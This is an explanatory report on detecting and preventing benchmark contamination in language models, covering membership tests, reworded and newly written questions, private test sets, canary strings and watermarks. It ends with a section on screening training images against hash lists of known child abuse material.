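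Two other methods are designed to work without a natural reference set, but both have problems. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates its own reference texts, but a typical benchmark has too little text to train a good generator. CoDeC measures whether showing the model another example from the same dataset lowers its confidence. It could broadly distinguish training sources from unrelated benchmarks, but it gave similar scores to the seen and unseen parts of one dataset. Across all three methods and 25 models, 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

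An auditor can check whether the seen and unseen texts are mismatched by training a classifier to tell them apart from the text alone, without using the model under test. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) reports this check for six of its own comparisons, in which the seen and unseen texts came from different collections. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95. A membership test could therefore score very well on such texts without detecting any memory of the training data.

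### How much contamination a test can find

Pooled tests need enough questions to detect the signal. Shihab and colleagues give a formula for the smallest share of seen questions that a test can reliably detect. Let $m$ be the number of questions and $e$ the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen ones. A test that gives a false alarm on 5% of clean benchmarks will detect contamination 80% of the time if the share of seen questions is at least

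$$\alpha_{\min}\approx\frac{2.49}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

An AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to an $e$ of about 0.18, and one of 0.7 to an $e$ of about 0.74, again assuming bell curves of equal width. The formula then gives these shares:

| Questions in the benchmark | AUROC of 0.55 | AUROC of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 164 | Not detectable | 26% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 14% | 3% |

If a contamination test is barely more accurate than guessing, a model that trained on 400 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions could still have a good chance of passing it.

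Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because they assume a large supply of clean questions for comparison. When Shihab and colleagues used the formula to choose sample sizes for nine well-matched comparisons, all nine samples were too small. Simulating the test on questions known to be in or out of the training data gave better estimates, but outsiders rarely have such questions for a closed model.

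Rewording weakens the signal further. The same researchers continued training a 160-million-parameter model on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, with four copies of each. Exact copies produced an effect of 1.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.70 for paraphrases. Training on the answers alone had no detectable effect. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting paraphrases would take about twice as many as detecting exact copies. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the researchers tested one small model and the training runs didn't contain equal amounts of each kind of copy.

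Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that the performance of such detectors often fell towards chance on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

### Comparing a question with its rewording

Finding unseen questions that match a benchmark is difficult, so some tests make a comparison set by rewording the benchmark itself. Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, describe a method with three steps:

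1. A language model rewords each question and leaves the correct answer unchanged.
2. The model under test answers both versions. For each answer, the auditor asks it whether the answer is correct and records the probability it gives to "Yes" as its confidence.
3. A paired t-test checks whether confidence is higher on the original questions.

If $\bar d$ is the average difference in confidence over $n$ questions and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences, the test statistic is

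$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

PaCoST reports contamination if the p-value, the probability of a difference in confidence at least this large arising by chance, is below 0.05. Even a tiny difference can meet this threshold. With 400 questions and a standard deviation of 0.2, an average difference of 0.02 is enough, because it gives $t=2$. A positive result therefore doesn't measure how much the benchmark score has risen.

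In a controlled trial, researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions from a benchmark newer than either model. PaCoST flagged both models as contaminated on those questions and neither on 400 questions left out of the training. Samples of 100 questions were enough for the test.

They then tested ten popular open models of the time on six benchmarks. By their threshold, 24 of the 60 model-benchmark pairs counted as contaminated, when chance alone would produce about three. But a clumsy rewording could also lower a model's confidence, even if the model had never seen the original, and PaCoST has no way to correct for this. The controlled trial showed no such effect, but it used only one benchmark, and some kinds of question are harder to reword well than others.

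PaCoST may well miss a model that trained on rewordings, because such a model would not necessarily be more confident about the original wording.

### Withholding part of the question

In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song and colleagues propose auditing models for contamination with their experiment, in which a model answers from another copy's notes. One full set of notes gives the baseline score. The researchers then replace it with one to nine noisy sets, produced under instructions to delete useful information, reword the question and add irrelevant material. They treat a score above the baseline as a sign of contamination.

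Between 4 and 10 of the 12 models beat their baselines, depending on the number of noisy sets. Qwen3-Next-80B beat its baseline in all nine settings, and Qwen3.5-35B had the largest gain, 26 percentage points.

These results are weak evidence of contamination. The researchers count any gain, even a single extra correct answer, as a violation and report no significance test. The largest gain started from a baseline of 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing if each question had four options. The same model scored exactly 0% in three of the noisy settings, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B did so in five. A model that guesses will get some multiple-choice questions right, so scores of zero suggest a fault in how the experiment produced or read the answers.

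The fairest comparison is between one full set of notes and one noisy set. In that comparison, the noise made 150 correct answers wrong and 112 wrong answers correct, so accuracy fell overall, as it should for a clean benchmark. The noisy notes clearly did better only when the model had eight or nine sets, which together may contain more information than one full set. Giving the model several full sets would have tested this explanation. Running the audit on newly written questions would have shown whether the gains were related to contamination.

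### Writing new questions

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has been public since 2021. To find out how much this had inflated models' scores, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write a new test, GSM1k, with 1,205 problems in the same style and no help from language models (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*).

A drop in score on new problems means little if they are harder than the old ones, so the two tests were matched on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. When people tried to pick the one new problem out of a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

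The worst-affected models of 2024 scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Most versions of Phi and Mistral showed some drop, while the leading models of the time showed almost none. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop didn't mean that a model could only recite memorized answers.

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) describes a way to correct for differences in difficulty between the two tests, using only the models' answers. The auditor runs a group of other models on both tests and fits a curve that predicts a model's score on the original from its score on the comparison test. In the paper's example, the curve predicts that a model scoring 60% on the comparison test should score 37% on the original. The model scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. The auditor then resamples both the questions and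 the other models to check whether chance could explain the difference.

This correction removes PaCoST's problem with clumsy rewordings, since a bad rewording should lower every model's score. It may partly explain why none of the 20 well-known models ConStat tested did significantly worse on reworded questions than expected. But PaCoST measures confidence while ConStat measures accuracy, and a model can lose confidence without losing accuracy. If the comparison models are contaminated, ConStat will underestimate the inflation.

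The comparison test has to measure the same ability in the same way. When Dekoninck and colleagues compared GSM8K with MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, Phi-2's GSM8K score appeared to be inflated by 36 points. They suspect that much of this gap came from the format, because models could work through a problem before answering on GSM8K but not on their MathQA test.

### What a gap proves

Suppose a model would solve 70% of a benchmark's questions without any contamination. These invented scores show how different training data could affect three tests of equal difficulty:

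| Training data | Original questions | Reworded questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Exact copies | 90% | 72% | 70% |
| Rewordings | 88% | 88% | 70% |
| Rewordings that taught the model this type of problem | 88% | 88% | 87% |

The model trained on exact copies scores 20 points higher on the original questions than on the new ones. With 500 questions in each test, the standard error of this gap is about 2.4 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If uncontaminated models scored 3 points lower on the new questions, contamination would account for about 17 points of the gap.

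This proves that the original score is a bad guide to how well the model handles new questions of the same kind, but not that the benchmark's questions were in the training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues point out that a developer can also get such a gap by collecting training data that resembles a benchmark, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but assigned a relatively low probability to the GSM8K questions. The researchers suspect that it learned the right reasoning steps from a reward model used in its training, even if the questions never appeared there.

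The model trained on rewordings scores equally well on original and reworded questions, so an auditor who compared only those scores would wrongly clear it. Dekoninck and colleagues saw this happen when they deliberately contaminated 18 models with GSM8K. The models that passed the reworded test were exactly those that had trained on rewordings or had gone through the data only once. Testing on new questions revealed contamination in all but one of the 18, and that model's score was inflated by only about 5 points.

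Those are also the cases an auditor is most likely to meet. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) points out that reworded questions can enter training unintentionally, through online discussions or through synthetic text from another model that closely mirrors a benchmark.

Testing with new questions can't detect contamination in the model in the last row either. Its training has improved its performance on the whole type of problem, as with the gains on unseen MuSR puzzles, so the lack of a gap doesn't show that the training data was clean.

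A strong model may also score too high for memorisation to produce a large gap. If it can solve 97% of the questions without having seen them, memorising every answer adds at most 3 points. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that the leading models they tested had small gaps either because the models could solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones, or because their developers had been more careful. They lean towards the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the training data.

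### What an auditor can report

A positive membership test shows that the model assigns the benchmark questions a higher probability than the comparison questions. An auditor needs good evidence that the two sets are otherwise alike before concluding that the model trained on the benchmark questions. A positive result from new questions supports a different claim, such as "this score is about 8 points higher than the model's performance on equivalent questions would predict", which is often what a customer needs to know. Neither result shows which questions leaked or whether anyone cheated.

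A negative result needs more qualification. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a result limited by the method and the auditor's access, not as evidence of a clean training corpus. An auditor could usefully report, for example, that the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting contamination if the model had seen at least 11% of the questions, and that it detected none. An auditor who can't estimate such a figure should report the test as inconclusive.

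Zarzecki and colleagues arguably go too far when they infer that Google's Gemma 3 models probably weren't trained on GSM8K's training questions. They base this on the fact that LLM Dataset Inference didn't flag the questions and that CoDeC scores were consistently low. Yet in the same study, LLM Dataset Inference missed the training questions of MedQA, a medical benchmark, in all seven medical models tested. The study better supports their broader conclusion that statistical tests can add to a developer's training data records but can't yet replace them.

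## Building benchmarks that do not depend on finding copies

Unlike an auditor of a finished model, a benchmark's designer can decide, before anyone can train on the questions, who may see them, how long to keep using them and whether to put a detectable mark in the text. Some of these measures work even if nobody searches the training data for copies.

### Keeping the questions private

A designer can publish a few sample questions, keep the rest and use them to test other people's models. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, does this with ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks. In the first two versions, the test taker works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The third version consists of small games without instructions. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes three sets of games:

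| Set | Games | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone |
| Semi-private | 55 | The foundation, and companies' servers during tests |
| Fully private | 55 | The foundation and a very small number of partners |

ARC Prize has a semi-private set because companies rarely hand over their models, so it has to send the games to their servers. It requires each company to agree not to retain the data, and it keeps web search off because a search could expose a question. It accepts that some questions may still leak over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

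Repeated testing can also leak information without revealing any question, because developers can use each score to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions to a test of 120 questions, and each version has an even chance of answering any question correctly. If the versions' scores vary independently, the best one will score about 58.5% on average, more than 8 points above its expected score, even though nobody has seen the questions. ARC Prize tells companies not to expect repeated rounds of testing that would help them improve a model.

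In August 2026, Google announced a pilot meant to keep benchmark questions from leaking through a company's servers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes running a Gemini Flash Lite model on an outside evaluator's questions inside a sealed cloud environment, where Google can't read the questions and the evaluator can't copy the model. Even without seeing the questions, a developer who tests many versions still learns from the scores. The evaluator also has to trust the environment, which in this pilot is Google's own cloud service.

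Secrecy makes a benchmark harder to check. Outsiders can't look for wrong answers or ambiguous questions, and they can't search open training data for copies the way Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo 3. Developers also can't remove text that matches a hidden question. ARC Prize partly makes up for this by publishing its testing code and having three outside academics review its methods, though they don't review every result.

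### Hidden questions that resemble public ones

A private test gives much less protection if its questions closely resemble public ones. A developer who trains a model on an enormous number of similar puzzles can raise its score on the private test without seeing any of the private questions. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, conclude that this has happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, although they can't tell whether it was accidental or deliberate.

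Chollet and colleagues' evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. While working on a puzzle, the model referred to the numbers 3 and 6 as green and magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours. The model had clearly trained on a lot of ARC-AGI material. But the public puzzles use the same colours, so this isn't evidence that private puzzles leaked. Chollet and colleagues also can't say how much the familiarity raised scores.

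For the third version, the foundation designed the private games to be unlike the public ones. It also compared games in pairs. If one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. This test is close to Spiesberger and colleagues' idea of a semantic duplicate, since it compares what a solver needs to know rather than how the games look.

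An early trial supports this approach. Researchers built helper programs for AI models around three of the public games, and the foundation then tested the programs on games the researchers hadn't seen. With one of these programs, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Preparing for one set of games can greatly improve scores on similar games without helping on different ones.

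### Questions newer than the model

A model can't have trained on a question written after its training ended, or on a rewording of that question. Cheng and colleagues list several benchmarks that rely on this, including LiveBench, which covers mathematics, coding and reasoning, and LiveCodeBench, which tests programming. The benchmarks' maintainers keep adding recent questions, so an evaluator can score each model on questions newer than its training data.

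The questions need to be written after all of a model's training has ended, including fine-tuning and later updates, and often only the developer knows that date for certain. This protection is temporary, because the next generation of models may train on this year's questions. A fair comparison of two models should use only questions written after both were trained, and there may not be many. With 50 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is about 7 points. If the new questions are also harder, a newer model may appear worse than an older one tested on earlier questions.

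A new question can still resemble an old one, because people who write questions reuse ideas. Most of the CodeForces duplicates in Olmo 3's data were different problems that needed the same algorithm. A competition problem written next month may well need an algorithm that appears many times in a model's training data. A recent date rules out copying but doesn't show that the problem is unfamiliar. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest drawing each test at random from a growing pool, which makes it harder for training data to cover the whole benchmark.

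### Questions generated from templates

A program can also write new questions for every test. The question about a train that leaves at 3:40 pm and arrives at 5:15 pm could become a template, which the program fills with a random departure time and journey length before calculating the answer. Cheng and colleagues describe several such systems. One turns existing questions into short programs that produce endless variants. DyVal builds reasoning problems from graphs, so the designer can control the number of steps, and S3Eval generates random tables and database queries about them.

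Memorised answers don't help on a test that generates new questions from a template, just as they didn't help Schaeffer and colleagues' small models when the numbers in MATH problems changed. But the test can't detect a model that has learned the method from reworded copies or from practice on the same template. Once the template is public, anyone can use it to generate unlimited training material. Practice of this kind was enough to raise Olmo 3's score on unseen MuSR puzzles.

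Templates suit subjects where a program can calculate the answer, such as arithmetic or database queries, but are much less useful for history or reading comprehension. Random numbers can make one version of a question harder than another, so every model in a comparison should get the same newly drawn questions. And 500 questions from 20 templates provide much less information than 500 unrelated ones, because a model that can't handle a template will probably fail most of its questions.

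### Rewording an old benchmark

*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPQA's 448 science questions at more than $120,000, or about $270 each. Updating an old benchmark automatically costs far less, and is meant to stop models from benefiting from memorised answers to the original questions.

To find out whether this works, researchers tested 20 ways of updating benchmark questions, using five benchmarks and ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They chose models that had passed three contamination tests, then deliberately contaminated each one by training it on the original questions. For mild contamination, they mixed the questions with 20,000 ordinary training examples and trained the model on the mixture once. For intensive contamination, they trained it on the questions alone three times.

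A good update has to leave the test measuring the same thing and remove the advantage of having seen the original. For each question $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the clean model answers the original correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Let $b_i$ be the clean model's result on the updated question, and $c_i$ the contaminated model's result on it. Over $n$ questions, the two measures are

$$\text{fidelity}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|a_i-b_i|,\qquad \text{resistance}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|b_i-c_i|$$

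These measures detect changes that may not show up in an average score. Suppose a clean model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after an update, but only 45 of those questions are the same. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but fidelity is only 0.70 because 30 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

These are some of the results for MMLU, averaged over the ten models:

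| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.865 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New question requiring analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Light edits gave almost no protection. Combining six changes gave only slightly more and altered nearly a third of the clean models' results. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning significantly improved resistance on every benchmark.

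Heavy rewording can also spoil a question. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, asks at what age people can vote. The six-change method moved the question to the United States, which made the listed answer wrong. Generating a new question from an old one resisted contamination much better, but the language model that wrote the question also supplied the answer. A person would need to check both, which would take back much of the effort saved by automation.

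Every method had a fidelity of at least 0.957 on RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and things, probably because clean models fail nearly all the questions in any wording. High fidelity on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the test still measures the same ability. Translating it into Chinese may not be a real exception, although it gave a fidelity of 0.962 and raised mild resistance from 0.709 to 0.966.

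The resistance figures probably exaggerate the effect of contamination, because Sun and colleagues compared each contaminated model with the same model before any fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning would also have changed some answers. This affects every method, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the individual figures. They also contaminated the models only with the original wording, and a reworded benchmark should work even less well on a model trained on rewordings.

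### Canary strings

A designer who publishes the questions can mark them with a canary string, a unique run of characters placed in every benchmark file so that developers can find and remove any document containing it. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included such a document. *BetterBench* (2024), which assesses the quality of AI benchmarks, recommends using either a canary string or test files encrypted with a publicly available key. Encryption stops web crawlers from collecting readable questions by accident, although anyone can use the key to decrypt them.

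Canary strings help with filtering only if developers look for them. The blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that the string from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, has turned up in GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and several versions of Claude, including Opus 4.5. People also include the string in blog posts about evaluation, so its presence doesn't prove that the models trained on the benchmark's questions.

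Google searches for the text of benchmark questions and ignores the strings. According to the post, this misses benchmarks Google hasn't thought of and discussions that reveal an answer. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that searching for the text is stronger because it also catches copies without a string. Each method catches some cases the other misses, so a developer could reasonably use both.

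Neither helps much with rewordings. Someone who restates a question on a forum has no reason to copy the canary string, and a model that rewrites web pages may well drop it. A document without the string can therefore still contain the whole benchmark in reworded form.

### Watermarked questions

A watermark is a hidden signal that someone puts into text or media before release so that it can be detected later. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, put one in the wording of the questions:

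1. A language model rewords each question. At every token, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list. The software raises the probability of choosing a green token.
2. The designer publishes only the reworded questions.
3. An auditor later feeds them to a suspect model and records which token the model rates most likely at each position. The auditor uses the key to count how many of these predictions are green.

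A model that hasn't trained on the marked questions should predict green tokens about half the time. If $G$ of $N$ predictions are green, the p-value is the probability of getting at least that many by chance:

$$p=P\left(\text{Binomial}(N,\tfrac12)\ge G\right)$$

A small excess of green predictions is enough to detect contamination if there are many predictions. In one test, 53% of about 47,000 predictions were green, giving a p-value of about $10^{-39}$. The same 53% among 1,000 predictions would give a p-value of 0.03. The p-value is the probability that a clean model would score this high. Sander and colleagues wrongly describe it as an upper limit on the probability that the model is clean.

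They trained billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens, adding different numbers of copies of three watermarked benchmarks. Two of these, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, are sets of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. The third was a sample of 5,000 questions from MMLU. The table gives the accuracy gain in percentage points and the p-value.

| Copies | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU sample |
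|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0; 0.5 | 0; 0.5 | 0; 0.13 |
| 4 | 4.3; 0.001 | 3.1; 0.06 | 5.1; 0.000002 |
| 8 | 9.5; 0.000003 | 9.9; 0.00003 | 10.2; below $10^{-12}$ |
| 16 | 18.2; below $10^{-12}$ | 24.9; below $10^{-12}$ | 23.5; below $10^{-12}$ |

The test easily detected every gain of more than 9 points. Its evidence was weaker for small gains on ARC-Challenge, which has the least text. Models of different sizes with similar gains on MMLU had similar p-values. This helps an auditor because the strength of the evidence reflects how much the copies raised the score, not just whether they were present.

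The test works only for copies that keep the marked wording. Sander and colleagues designed it for accidental contamination and acknowledge that further rewording could weaken the mark, but they didn't measure by how much. A developer's synthetic data could also weaken the mark unintentionally. Even if the test finds nothing, the model may have learned the answers from reworded copies.

Marking the questions can also damage them. The Llama models tested ranked in the same order on the marked and original versions of ARC-Easy, but some questions stopped making sense, particularly in mathematics. On the MMLU sample, a small model's score rose from 38% to 42%. The score also rose when the researchers reworded the questions without a mark, so the rewording probably caused the increase.

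The test requires access to the model's predictions, so the developer of a closed model would have to run it. It also loses power if the suspect model splits text into tokens differently from the model that did the rewording. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) reports that Sander and colleagues' test failed to detect contamination with a weaker watermark and four copies of each question in 2 billion tokens. STAMP's own method, which also uses watermarked rewordings, succeeded in the same comparison.

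It isn't clear how well such marks survive a full-sized training run. Four copies of the three benchmarks made up about 0.02% of Sander and colleagues' training text. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) reports detecting another paraphrase-based mark after further training on 5 billion tokens, in which each marked dataset made up less than 0.001% of the text. Large developers train on thousands of times as much text, and the effect of exact copies can fade as training continues.

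### Choosing a control benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control benchmark alongside each main one to show whether a gain carries over. The control should come from the same field, and the model should score well above chance on it.

On TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, Olmo 3 scored 28%, which is close to chance. If it guessed whenever it couldn't solve a puzzle, it solved only about 5% of them. A 50% increase in the number it solved would raise its score to only about 30%, a change smaller than the standard error. Improvement is also hard to detect when a score is close to 100%, because there is little room left for it to rise.

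The control should also use the same format as the main benchmark, unlike MathQA in Dekoninck and colleagues' comparison with GSM8K. For a model that scores about 60%, each test needs roughly 1,500 questions to detect a 5-point change four times out of five. Comparing results question by question can reduce that number.

Before relying on a control, an evaluator could train a model on material that teaches the skill and check that the control score rises. HumanEval has passed something like this test as a control for MBPP, since scores on it rose after training on other Python exercises.

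The control needs the same protection from contamination as the main benchmark. If the training data contains rewordings of both, both scores will rise and a narrow gain will look like a broad one. A private or newly written control reduces that risk.

### How benchmarks of 2026 combine these measures

ARC-AGI-3 combines hidden questions, regular replacement and a private set unlike the public one. When it appeared, every leading model scored below 1% on the semi-private games. Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

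Copying is unlikely to explain scores on hidden games, so these scores are good evidence that the model can master unfamiliar games of this kind. The foundation wants its official ranking to cover only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark, but it can't inspect a closed model's training data to see how many similar games the model practised on. The 37-point difference between the two scores came from the testing software, so reports of private scores should also explain clearly how the test was run.

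ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores. People can train on the public tasks, so if the gap narrows, the semi-private ones may have leaked. Interpreting the gap requires knowing which set is harder, but ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent on this point. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, while according to the testing policy they are harder, and scores should be higher on the semi-private set. The gap also stops being useful once a model scores close to 100% on both sets.

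*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, combines a private set with a canary string. Its maintainers search everything a model produces during the test for exact matches to the string, then for close ones. If a model reproduces the string although its developer never had access to the public files, they conclude that the private set has leaked. But both sets carry the same string, and a developer can pick up the public files through a web crawl. Using a different string in each set would show which one the model had seen.

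## Screening images against lists of known content

Benchmark designers can replace leaked questions, but screening for illegal photographs still depends on finding copies, because the copies are illegal too. A company can check images against a list of known content without holding the originals, because analysts examine each image once and share only its hash.

### Who keeps the lists

Child-protection organisations keep the main lists of child sexual abuse images. These organisations include the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) puts its list at over 3 million verified hashes and recommends using it to keep known images out of training data.

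According to The Star, the two main reasons to screen training data are that training on these images could make a model better at producing similar ones, and that every further use of them harms the children they show. Google and OpenAI told the reporters that they scan their training data and have reported suspected images to NCMEC. Meta and Anthropic also scan theirs, and Anthropic said it had reported none.

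A match means only that an image resembles a listed one, and a count of matches is easy to misread. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports marked "Generative AI", about 380,000 of them from Amazon. News coverage described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that all of Amazon's reports were matches between its training data and a list of images of real victims. The reporting form had one checkbox for both AI-generated images and matches found in training data. NCMEC also told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports included neither the file nor its hash, which left investigators with almost nothing to follow up.

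### The LAION-5B case

LAION-5B is a public dataset of about 5.8 billion links to captioned web images. Developers used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion image generators. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search of the dataset for child sexual abuse images using cryptographic hashes, Microsoft's perceptual hash PhotoDNA, a search for similar images, and classifiers. The search found hundreds of known images, as well as new ones that outside organisations later verified. Some came from mainstream social media, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The researchers never viewed the images and sent the matches to child-protection organisations.

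The nonprofit that made the dataset withdrew it the day before Thiel's report came out. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. LAION (2024) gives these figures for the hashes it received and the links they matched:

| Source of the hashes | Hashes | Matching links |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
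| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All sources, counting each link once | | 2,236 |

The two large lists produced very different numbers of matches. A developer who had screened the dataset with only the Internet Watch Foundation's list would have found 18 links, so using more than one list is worthwhile.

The number of links to images known to LAION's partners could exceed 2,236, which LAION calls a "strict upper bound" because many of the links were probably dead. The search compared exact hashes of image files and web addresses, so it could not find a listed image that a website had resized or recompressed, unless Thiel had already found that copy another way.

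The table gives some idea of how much exact matching misses. The two child-protection lists together account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, so at least 1,089, or nearly half, matched only Thiel's hashes. Those hashes came from a search that also used PhotoDNA and classifiers. Some of these images may have been new rather than altered copies of listed ones.

However, exact hashes let LAION remove matching links without downloading or looking at any images, because it had already computed the hashes in 2023 so that users could check whether anyone had replaced the image behind a link. Computing perceptual hashes would have required the images.

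### From a picture to a short code

A perceptual hash keeps the coarse structure of a picture and discards the detail. The simplest kind works in four steps:

1. Shrink the picture to a small grid of grey squares.
2. Write a 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and a 0 for each of the others.
3. Count the positions at which this code differs from a listed one. This count is the Hamming distance.
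4. Report a match if the distance is no greater than a chosen threshold.

Suppose a picture shrinks to a grid of nine squares, with brightness measured from 0 for black to 255 for white:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 210 | 190 |
| 60 | 70 | 180 |
| 50 | 40 | 80 |

The average is 120, so the code is 111001000. Brightening the whole picture by 20 raises every square and the average by the same amount, so the code stays the same. Darkening only the square at 180 to 110 lowers the average to about 112 and changes that square's bit from 1 to 0. The new code is at a distance of 1 from the old one, so it still matches under a threshold of 1.

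Practical hashes use more bits and describe the picture's structure better. PDQ, a hash developed by Meta, shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 grey values. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, and records 256 bits about the coarser patterns. A screener has to measure how often false matches occur instead of calculating it from the length of the code, because the codes of real pictures are more alike than random codes. Two random 256-bit codes would differ in about 128 bits and would almost never match closely by chance.

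### Does changing one pixel defeat a list?

The Fortune article *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (Gioino, 2026) describes a photograph of the Statue of Liberty in which someone slightly changes the shade of one pixel. According to the article, this gives the photograph a completely new fingerprint, and hashing technology no longer recognises it.

This is true of cryptographic hashes, such as the ones used to clean LAION-5B, but not of perceptual hashes. In a picture of 900 by 900 pixels, each square of the nine-square hash above averages 90,000 pixels, so turning one white pixel black lowers the square's brightness by about 0.003. That can flip a bit of the hash only if the square was almost exactly at the average, and even then the threshold normally allows for one changed bit.

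Gioino is right that a list can't identify an entirely new AI-generated image, regardless of how sensitive the hash is, because nobody has listed the image.

### How many altered copies the methods find

Some of the best measurements of perceptual hashes come from research on a different kind of registry, which lets anyone who finds a copy of an image look up its origin. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested 21 image methods on a registry of 98,985 product photographs. They altered 2,000 of the photographs in 35 ways and searched the registry for each altered copy.

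To set the thresholds, they altered photographs of unregistered products in the same ways. They used half of these photographs to choose each method's threshold so that one in ten million pairs of an unregistered and a registered image would match. They kept the other half to test the thresholds on new pictures. On that half, PDQ wrongly matched 267 of 26,820 altered images, or 1.0%. This is about what one would expect from comparing each image with almost 100,000 others when one in ten million pairs matches.

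The table shows the share of altered copies that each of five methods found at this threshold. The last column gives the share whose closest match in the registry was the original, whether or not the score passed the threshold.

| Method | Type | Found | Original ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| pHash, 64 bits | Perceptual hash | 37.3% | 56.3% |
| PDQ | Perceptual hash | 49.5% | 57.9% |
| OpenCLIP | General embedding | 35.6% | 86.4% |
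| DINOv2-B | General embedding | 65.0% | 87.2% |
| ISC21 winner | Trained to detect copies | 75.5% | 91.9% |

OpenCLIP usually ranked the right image first, but it also gave high scores to unrelated images, so a threshold strict enough to exclude those rejected most of the true copies. A screener needs a threshold because nearly all the images it checks have no original on the list, so it can't just accept the closest match.

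PDQ's miss rate of about 50% is an equally weighted average over 35 alterations. Every method recognised nearly all copies after compression, resizing or a change of colour or brightness. The hashes failed mainly on geometric changes, which move the picture's contents relative to the grid. All the methods did worst on overlays, where the copy is only part of a larger image, because a single code has to describe the whole image.

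The miss rate in practice therefore depends on how people alter the images they share. If most copies are only resized or recompressed, PDQ will miss very few. The study doesn't show how common each alteration is among listed images. It also doesn't test images that a generator has completely redrawn, or PhotoDNA, whose licence allows only child-safety uses.

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested partial edits, including some in which a neural network filled in a missing region. PDQ ranked the original first for 74.6% of the edited images, and DINOv2-S, a smaller version of DINOv2-B, did so for 93.4%. Whether the similarity between an edited image and its original still passed a strict threshold depended heavily on how much of the picture had changed.

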